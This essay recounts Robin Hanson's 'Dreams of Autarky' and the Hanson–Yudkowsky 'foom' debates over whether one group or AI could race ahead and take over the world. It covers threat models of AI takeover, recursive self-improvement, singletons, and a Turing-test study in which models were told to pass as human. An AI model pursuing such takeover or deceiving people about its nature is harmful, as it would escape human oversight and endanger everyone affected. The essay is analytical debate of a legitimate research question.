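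In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson also explains how a general-purpose machine could beat specialised ones. General computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, even though the latter were faster and used less energy, because general computers could be made in huge numbers and writing a program was easier than designing a new device. General-purpose factories might likewise displace specialised ones if retooling and design became cheap enough. Even then, a household with its own factory would depend on others for most product designs, and Hanson expects design, marketing and regulation to make up most of a product's price.

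### Software and the Turing test

Hanson's argument about AI depends on where the knowledge in an economy resides. Small pieces of software are cheap to use and copy, he wrote, but expensive to adapt, because each one relies on the system around it. Human workers are expensive to use, but they have broad common sense and can adapt. Firms therefore give machines the narrow, repetitive jobs and leave the rest to people. A machine that passes the Turing test would have to combine human adaptability with the low price of software in a single module. Hanson allowed that uploading a brain might produce one. He didn't find the prospects for other methods encouraging, and mentioned CYC, a project to give computers common-sense knowledge, as one attempt so far.

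In the post of 9 September 1999, Hanson ended with a forecast that software may gradually become "much smarter than people" well before anybody bothers to build one module able to pass the test. In the 2001 text he added the word "collectively", which makes it clearer that he is comparing people with all software taken together, a great many specialised programs that each do a part of the work.

A single module has since passed a Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the study, first released in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 of these games. If judges couldn't tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the human half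 the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time with the same instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time, so they could recognise at least some machines.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games, although the researchers still told it to convince the judge that it was human. Because five minutes is short, they repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which won 59 percent. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit and let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. They had expected it to do worse in Finnish, but 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly,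 16 wrongly, and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges might have had a modest ability to tell the human from the machine that the experiment didn't detect.

Jones and Bergen think the test measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. But the models passed by Hanson's definition, which requires only fooling the person.

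Hanson's forecast is hard to defend. Computers together could already outdo any person at arithmetic in 1999, so "much smarter" must have meant something that had not yet happened. In 2025, all software combined still couldn't do much of the skilled work that people did. Hanson had hedged with "may", but he got the order wrong, and probably the reason too. He expected few people to bother with a broad, self-contained module when narrow ones were cheaper. Firms built broad models because the breadth was useful, and the researchers needed only to add a page of instructions. The developers depended on the rest of the world in another way, since the models got their common sense from text that millions of other people had written.

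### What a local singularity would need

Hanson describes a local singularity as beginning with a sudden advance that makes a group better at producing further advances in the same area. The group repeats this many times, fast enough and at first quietly enough that nobody stops it. He contrasts this with the way the world economy has grown, where each part depends on advances made elsewhere. For example, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. He adds that isolated small regions grew more slowly in the past.

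For a local singularity to happen, he says, two assumptions must hold for some area of technology:

- Progress in that area depends only on advances in the same area, which a small group of researchers can go on producing at will.
- Great progress in that area alone is enough to let the group take over the world.

A laboratory that could keep improving its chess program forever without outside help would satisfy the first assumption, but that wouldn't enable it to conquer anyone. Hanson writes that the world has not yet seen a technology that fits the description. That is a reason to demand good evidence from people who expect one, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because they are predicting something new.

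In 1996 Clemmensen asked Hanson what could slow nanotechnology down, given that good nanotechnology helps people build better nanotechnology. Hanson replied that such feedback implies change at some speed, but not necessarily a fast one. People still have to imagine, design, test, tune and market each improvement. In his later nanotechnology paper, he conceded that a factory able to copy itself in much less than a year could give a large and destabilizing lead to the first commercial or military power to build it. The size of the lead would depend on how expensive production had been just before. How suddenly it appeared would depend on how fast the factory copies itself, how far behind the competitors are, and whether anyone has designs ready for it to make.

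Blenkinsop thought the scenario had precedents. In a coup, somebody seizes the connections that control a country's soldiers and tanks, and a technological takeover would be another way to try this. He didn't think Hanson had shown that such a takeover was impossible. He wrote that a person worried about radio a century earlier would have been foolish to predict that nobody would adopt it soon because it would ruin the world's interdependence. Still, he agreed that technology advances by trial and error, which makes a takeover by technology alone unlikely. He recalled an Arthur C. Clarke story in which advanced warships lose to cruder ones because the advanced ships still have bugs.

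Hanson replied on 17 September 1999 that a coup is an ancient fear, so people watch for one and suppress it early. Those who fear a local singularity believe that few people would be watching for the decisive advance or able to stop it, which he found hard to take seriously. He shared Blenkinsop's intuition about trial and error, but said he faced the question of why others had such different intuitions. Answering that psychological question wouldn't show who was right.

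Eliezer Yudkowsky, the reader mentioned earlier who gave a minimum size for a takeover, answered within an hour and a half. He thought a large country was more likely to succeed than a small one or a corporation. He wrote that a small laboratory couldn't do it unless AI had advanced to "semiautomated design" by the time somebody built the first assembler. He thought people's intuitions differed because they pictured the technology differently. In his view, even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could get past their defences and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson accepted the point about size, but thought Yudkowsky vastly underestimated the difficulty of taking over the world, a problem that the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain fail to solve in every episode.

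In the original post, Hanson wrote only of "one small group". The 2001 text keeps that phrase but adds that "a small country or large corporation" would make the advances. This makes the scenario more plausible, because a large corporation already has many kinds of specialist and the money to hire more. But Hanson still stated the two assumptions in terms of "a small group of researchers", and he didn't include Yudkowsky's exception for automated design. He mentions a program that learns to improve itself until it can far outthink any human, but only as one version of the scenario.

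People who feared a takeover, among them Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Joy, expected somebody to get far ahead before everyone else caught up. When Hibbert read the essay in July 2000, he thought Hanson should also have stressed that people depend on each other for inventions and discoveries as well as for goods. Hanson replied the next day that he had put less emphasis on this because the case "isn't quite as strong here", though he still called it reasonably strong.

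He didn't explain why it was weaker, but the admission matters more for the local singularity than for the other cases. A group that wants to pull ahead can buy its food, chips and electricity from the rest of the world, and needs an advantage only in its own research. Most of Hanson's evidence concerns goods, which a supplier can refuse to sell. Critics later objected that a published idea is harder to withhold, so a firm might use everyone else's discoveries and share none of its own.

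## How did the essays enter later disputes about AI takeoff?

A year before he posted "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson tried to get people who expected a sudden leap in machine intelligence to state their reasons. He organized a discussion of Vernor Vinge's "singularity", the upheaval Vinge expected once minds smarter than humans exist. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge responded. Anyone could join in on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

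Vinge distinguished a very fast "hard takeoff" from a gradual "soft" one. He guessed that a very hard one was most likely, but he wouldn't argue for it. Hanson gave up on him with the words "O.K. Uncle" and turned to Yudkowsky. On 17 September Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. He asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and suggested evolution, the growth of cities and the record of AI research, among others. Yudkowsky had told Hanson six days earlier that nobody could resolve a battle of analogies. He said people should debate how a specific AI would develop, but nobody had one to examine.

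### Shrinking doubling times

On 18 September Hanson discussed a passage on Yudkowsky's website that he considered the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. If computers as capable as those engineers took over the work, they would spend two years on the first doubling. They would then run twice as fast, so they would do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, and the doubling after that would take six months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing power would become infinite.

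Hanson thought this could mean two things. The first was that the pace of hardware progress depends on all the thinking humanity does. But the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace, and for most of history the population had grown while computers didn't improve at all. The second was that the pace depends on the thinking that goes into hardware research. Hanson believed that progress hadn't sped up in proportion to the number of researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures. If the number of researchers doubled next year, he wrote, "I don't think we'd expect a halving of the hardware doubling time."

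Yudkowsky's sum depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each takes one and a half times as much as the last, the total is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra thought required, and hardware keeps doubling every two years. Hanson's evidence suggests that the work gets harder. But researchers may also duplicate each other's work, in which case adding people would help less than making the same people think faster.

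Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as his technical argument. He agreed that nobody could justify continuing the series forever, and thought it left out the most important thing, improvements in intelligence as opposed to speed. His real grounds, he wrote, were that he thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, a claim Hanson could hardly check. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would give exponential growth, but not why the growth would be explosive.

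### Could uploads do what computers had not?

In a message to the list titled *Robin Hanson*, Hal Finney (2004) forwarded a new essay in which Hanson predicted that the world economy might soon double every week or two. Hanson had noticed that each earlier change in the growth rate, such as the arrival of farming and then industry, made growth at least 150 times faster. If the pattern held, the next change would come within about seventy years. He thought the most likely cause was machines able to do almost everything people do, and he expected uploads to supply them within half a century or so. Finney asked how this fitted with Hanson's earlier doubt that any single technology could speed up growth so much so quickly.

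The doubt comes from Hanson's 1998 article *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, where he argued that production needs many inputs, so if one becomes very cheap, the others still limit output. Computers were getting cheaper fast, but it still took years to train a professional who understood both computers and the business that wanted to use them. Electricity that was free to generate would change little at first, because he thought most of its price came from transporting it.

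Uploads would remove the bottleneck in Hanson's first example, since copies come already trained. The 2004 essay supports this reading, since Hanson explains there that cheap land or energy would make little difference because people spend so little on them, whereas about 70 percent of world income pays for labour. The remaining bottlenecks would be factories, mines and everything else that takes time however many workers there are, and Hanson didn't show that these could double every week.

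In Hanson's example, world growth is 6 percent in 2040, 14 percent in 2043 and 500 percent in 2046. Because these figures are for the whole economy, they don't show whether one firm could pull ahead of its rivals.

### Tools that improve tools

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.

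Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool. It finds tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge when it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

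Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to nuclear fission. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each one causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining pile at a *k* of only 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had a *k* well below 1, because a computer mouse doesn't design a better mouse. If a program makes itself 20 percent faster, and each gain leads to another a fifth as large, the total improvement levels off at 25 percent.

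This explains how a small difference in design could have an enormous effect. It doesn't show that *k* would be above 1 for an AI, and Yudkowsky's best example of a program that improved its own methods, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, stalled.

### How far ahead could one project get?

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson applied the takeoff question to uploads, which he and Yudkowsky now called "ems". He expected dozens of groups to try making one once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail. When one succeeded, money would pour into the others, and he didn't expect the leader to stay much more than a year ahead. The leader would still have to make its ems cheaper, find customers, win over regulators and persuade firms to reorganise. The winners might become fantastically rich, and a leading country might even dominate the world as Britain once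 did, but Hanson thought information would leak too fast for anyone to take over completely.

Hanson used the same idea to explain why humans had left chimpanzees so far behind. A useful mutation can't spread from one species to another the way a farming method spreads between neighbours. Yudkowsky replied that humans would be in the chimpanzees' position, because a person couldn't install a better algorithm in her own brain even if AIs shared every discovery with each other. This is a good reason to think that humans could fall behind AIs as a group, which is a different outcome from one AI project outgrowing all the others. Yudkowsky feared both outcomes. He warned that several AIs might trade improvements, advance together and destroy everything people value, in which case the wide spread of progress that Hanson expected wouldn't protect anybody.

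Shulman concentrated on what the leader would do before selling anything. Once an em costs less than a human engineer, he argued, the project can run its own researchers as ems, in as many copies as its hardware allows. He described this with three quantities: *s* is the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

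ds/dt = h · e(s),

so research adds to *s*, which raises *e*, which speeds up research. Shulman thought that a government could give the project a large share of a country's computers and set off an explosion.

More hardware speeds up everything in this equation but doesn't change the shape of the curve. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles at a steady rate. With ten times the hardware, a project that was doubling its stock of research every year would double it about every five weeks. Growth runs away to infinity only if *e* rises faster than *s*, which again depends on how hard it is to find the next improvement. But a project that doubles every five weeks would seriously worry rivals who still double every year.

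Hanson's main objection was that the leader gives up rental income on every em it uses for research, so its research costs as much as any customer's would. Yudkowsky thought the leader would pay less for its researchers than everyone else. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Hanson and Miller are right that low costs alone don't give the leader a growing advantage. But their argument works best if the leader rents out its ems, because rivals can then hire them and catch up. Rivals can't do that while the leader keeps all its ems for itself, however much they borrow.

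### Loyal copies

Shulman also thought copying would allow an unusually unified group. A project could scan a few able people who shared an ideology and make millions of copies. It could test their loyalty exhaustively and restore a saved version whenever a copy began to change its mind. Hanson doubted early ems would cooperate so well. He expected firms to choose them for sanity and earning power, and asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?"

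Shulman's next post cited "If Uploads Come First" and used its economics to argue against Hanson. He imagined a server farm running copies of a programmer named Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, will work for less. The Alices can't pay their rent and face mass deletion. If they and all the other ems who expect the same fate resist, the hardware's owners are likely to lose it. If the owners can control ems well enough to prevent this, Shulman argued, somebody could use the same control to rule the world as a singleton.

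Hanson replied that people in poor societies had often accepted death and extreme inequality without living under totalitarian rule. As precautions, he suggested that lenders guarantee each em a cheap, slow retirement, train members of one copy family for several trades, or let copies of the same person own the hardware and decide when to switch it off. He compared repossessing a body to repossessing a car.

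These measures weaken Shulman's dilemma, since most of them work by giving ems less reason to revolt and would be of little use to a dictator. They don't answer his other point, about a government that picks loyal people from the start. Hanson had assumed that projects would mainly seek profit, but Shulman thought it absurd that a president who understood the consequences would leave such a project in private hands.

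### "Dreams of Autarky" as a reply

The 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", entered the debate on 27 November 2008, just after Yudkowsky published "Total Nano Domination", in which he asked when a group could grow without the rest of the world. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity from others, so he couldn't improve them himself. A factory that could build anything from atoms, including more factories, would contain its own supply chain. With uploaded researchers, it would also contain its own research department.

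Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could come gradually, with no country suddenly far ahead. He conceded that a country with only the factory would still need weapon designs before it could conquer anyone, and that debugging them would take a long time. Self-replication would also arrive by degrees, so when one country had machines that made 99 percent of their own parts, others would have machines that made 90 percent.

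Uploads made him less confident. If they ran 10,000 times faster than people, a fifty-minute lead would give them almost a year of working time. If they used that time to find another way to think 50 percent faster, they would extend the lead. He didn't expect this, since he thought a hostile AI would probably come first, but he used the scenario to argue that races become less stable as each competitor does more for itself.

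Hanson answered by posting selections from his old essay "Dreams of Autarky" and adding that their relevance "should be obvious". In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Hanson replied that automated factories could still specialise and send each other parts. They did not settle whether research would become as self-contained as Yudkowsky imagined, which mattered more to Yudkowsky's argument than factory automation did.

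A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently Tim Tyler, thought Hanson was wrong to focus on isolated groups. He wrote that the danger came from firms like Google, which use everyone else's ideas and keep some of their own improvements to themselves. Such a firm gives up only the money it could have made by selling its private tools. In another thread on the blog, Tyler added that software is easier to hide than most inventions, because a company can keep the program on its own server. Hanson asked him to show that this gave first movers unusually large advantages.

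The objection is strong because it accepts everything Hanson said about the benefits of trade. Its importance depends on how much the firm's secrets raise its productivity. Suppose published ideas make every firm 20 percent more productive each year, and one firm's private ideas add a further 2 percent to its own productivity. After ten years it is only 22 percent ahead of the others. If its private ideas add 20 percent a year, it is more than six times as productive as they are. So a firm that hoards its discoveries gets far ahead only if it does an unusually large share of the useful research itself, which AI researchers inside the firm might make possible.

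### War and winner-take-all

Two days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that fear of a takeover could help cause one. He reasoned that if each side believes the other wants total victory, neither will trade or share technology. He quoted his 1994 essay on how sudden the change might be, and granted that if uploads arrived late, one group could gain enormous wealth. But he saw no reason for that group to use its wealth to start a war unless it believed it was already in one.

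Yudkowsky replied that the technology itself might decide the matter. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth, and no one can take over even if nobody shares.
- Progress is steep, and one party will dominate unless the parties share.
- Progress contains cliffs, and somebody gets the option of taking over even if everyone has shared until then.

He thought Hanson's fears could be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He put nanotechnology in that case and AI in the third. This is a useful way to state the disagreement, but which case AI belongs in was the point in dispute.

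In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked why Hanson so disliked the idea of a single world power, or "singleton". He argued that an AI with the option of taking over the world needn't harm anybody if its makers had given it good values. He was more afraid of a future without any central authority, in which competitors waste the resources of space fighting each other and nobody can stop a sadist from torturing the minds he owns. If no AI could take over, he hoped uploads would set up a world constitution under majority control. Hanson agreed that some kinds of singleton might be desirable, but he worried about the conflict needed to create one. He wrote that a project announcing its AI would take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of war on everyone else.

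### After the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject live in June 2011, and Hanson wrote about it again in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) starts from the premise of his 1994 magazine essay and takes the upload scenario much further. Its reception was mixed. Econlib's reviewer could have accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument, but complained that Hanson's reasoning from it wasn't rigorous. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) was warmer about Hanson himself, and the reviewer counted him among the greatest influences on his thinking. He traced this to reading Hanson's blog around 2008, so the review is better evidence of the blog's influence than of the essay's.

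The influence of "Dreams of Autarky" is less certain. In a proposal to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, with a budget starting in May 2016, Hanson offered to spend three years studying a "multipolar" future, in which AI arrives but no single party dominates. He listed brain emulation, the steady accumulation of software tools, and a breakthrough in the design of minds as three ways machines might first reach human ability. The second closely resembles his prediction at the end of "Dreams of Autarky", though he could have reached the same view through his later work.

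### The dispute in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work that Hanson had expected uploads to do, so the old argument about takeoff applies to the companies that train them. By December 2026, several of these companies were close together in the lead and the best downloadable models were only months behind, which is roughly how Hanson thought a race would go. The leading companies also build their systems in broadly similar ways, whereas in 2008 Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to differ too much to use each other's discoveries easily.

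But a lag of a few months is reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. If the leaders double some ability every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 percent of their ability. If they double it every month, the follower has less than 2 percent. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if the lag stayed constant, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of a fifty-minute lead.

The public race also doesn't show everything, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, and AI writes most of their code. This resembles Shulman's account of a project that puts its first ems to work on its own research, though the laboratories didn't necessarily get the idea from him. It is also what the commenter feared from Google. But the laboratories also sell access to very capable models, as Hanson expected, and their rivals can learn from those models.

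Whether AI research now accelerates itself depends on what AI can do besides programming. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of the time a laboratory needs to make an advance. If AI cuts that time to zero, the laboratory works only about 1.7 times as fast, because it must still choose what to try, run the experiments and wait for chips. Hanson's 1998 argument about bottlenecks applies here. If AI also takes over the choosing and learns more from each experiment, the limit on the speedup rises, and the hardware that the laboratory can't make for itself becomes more important.
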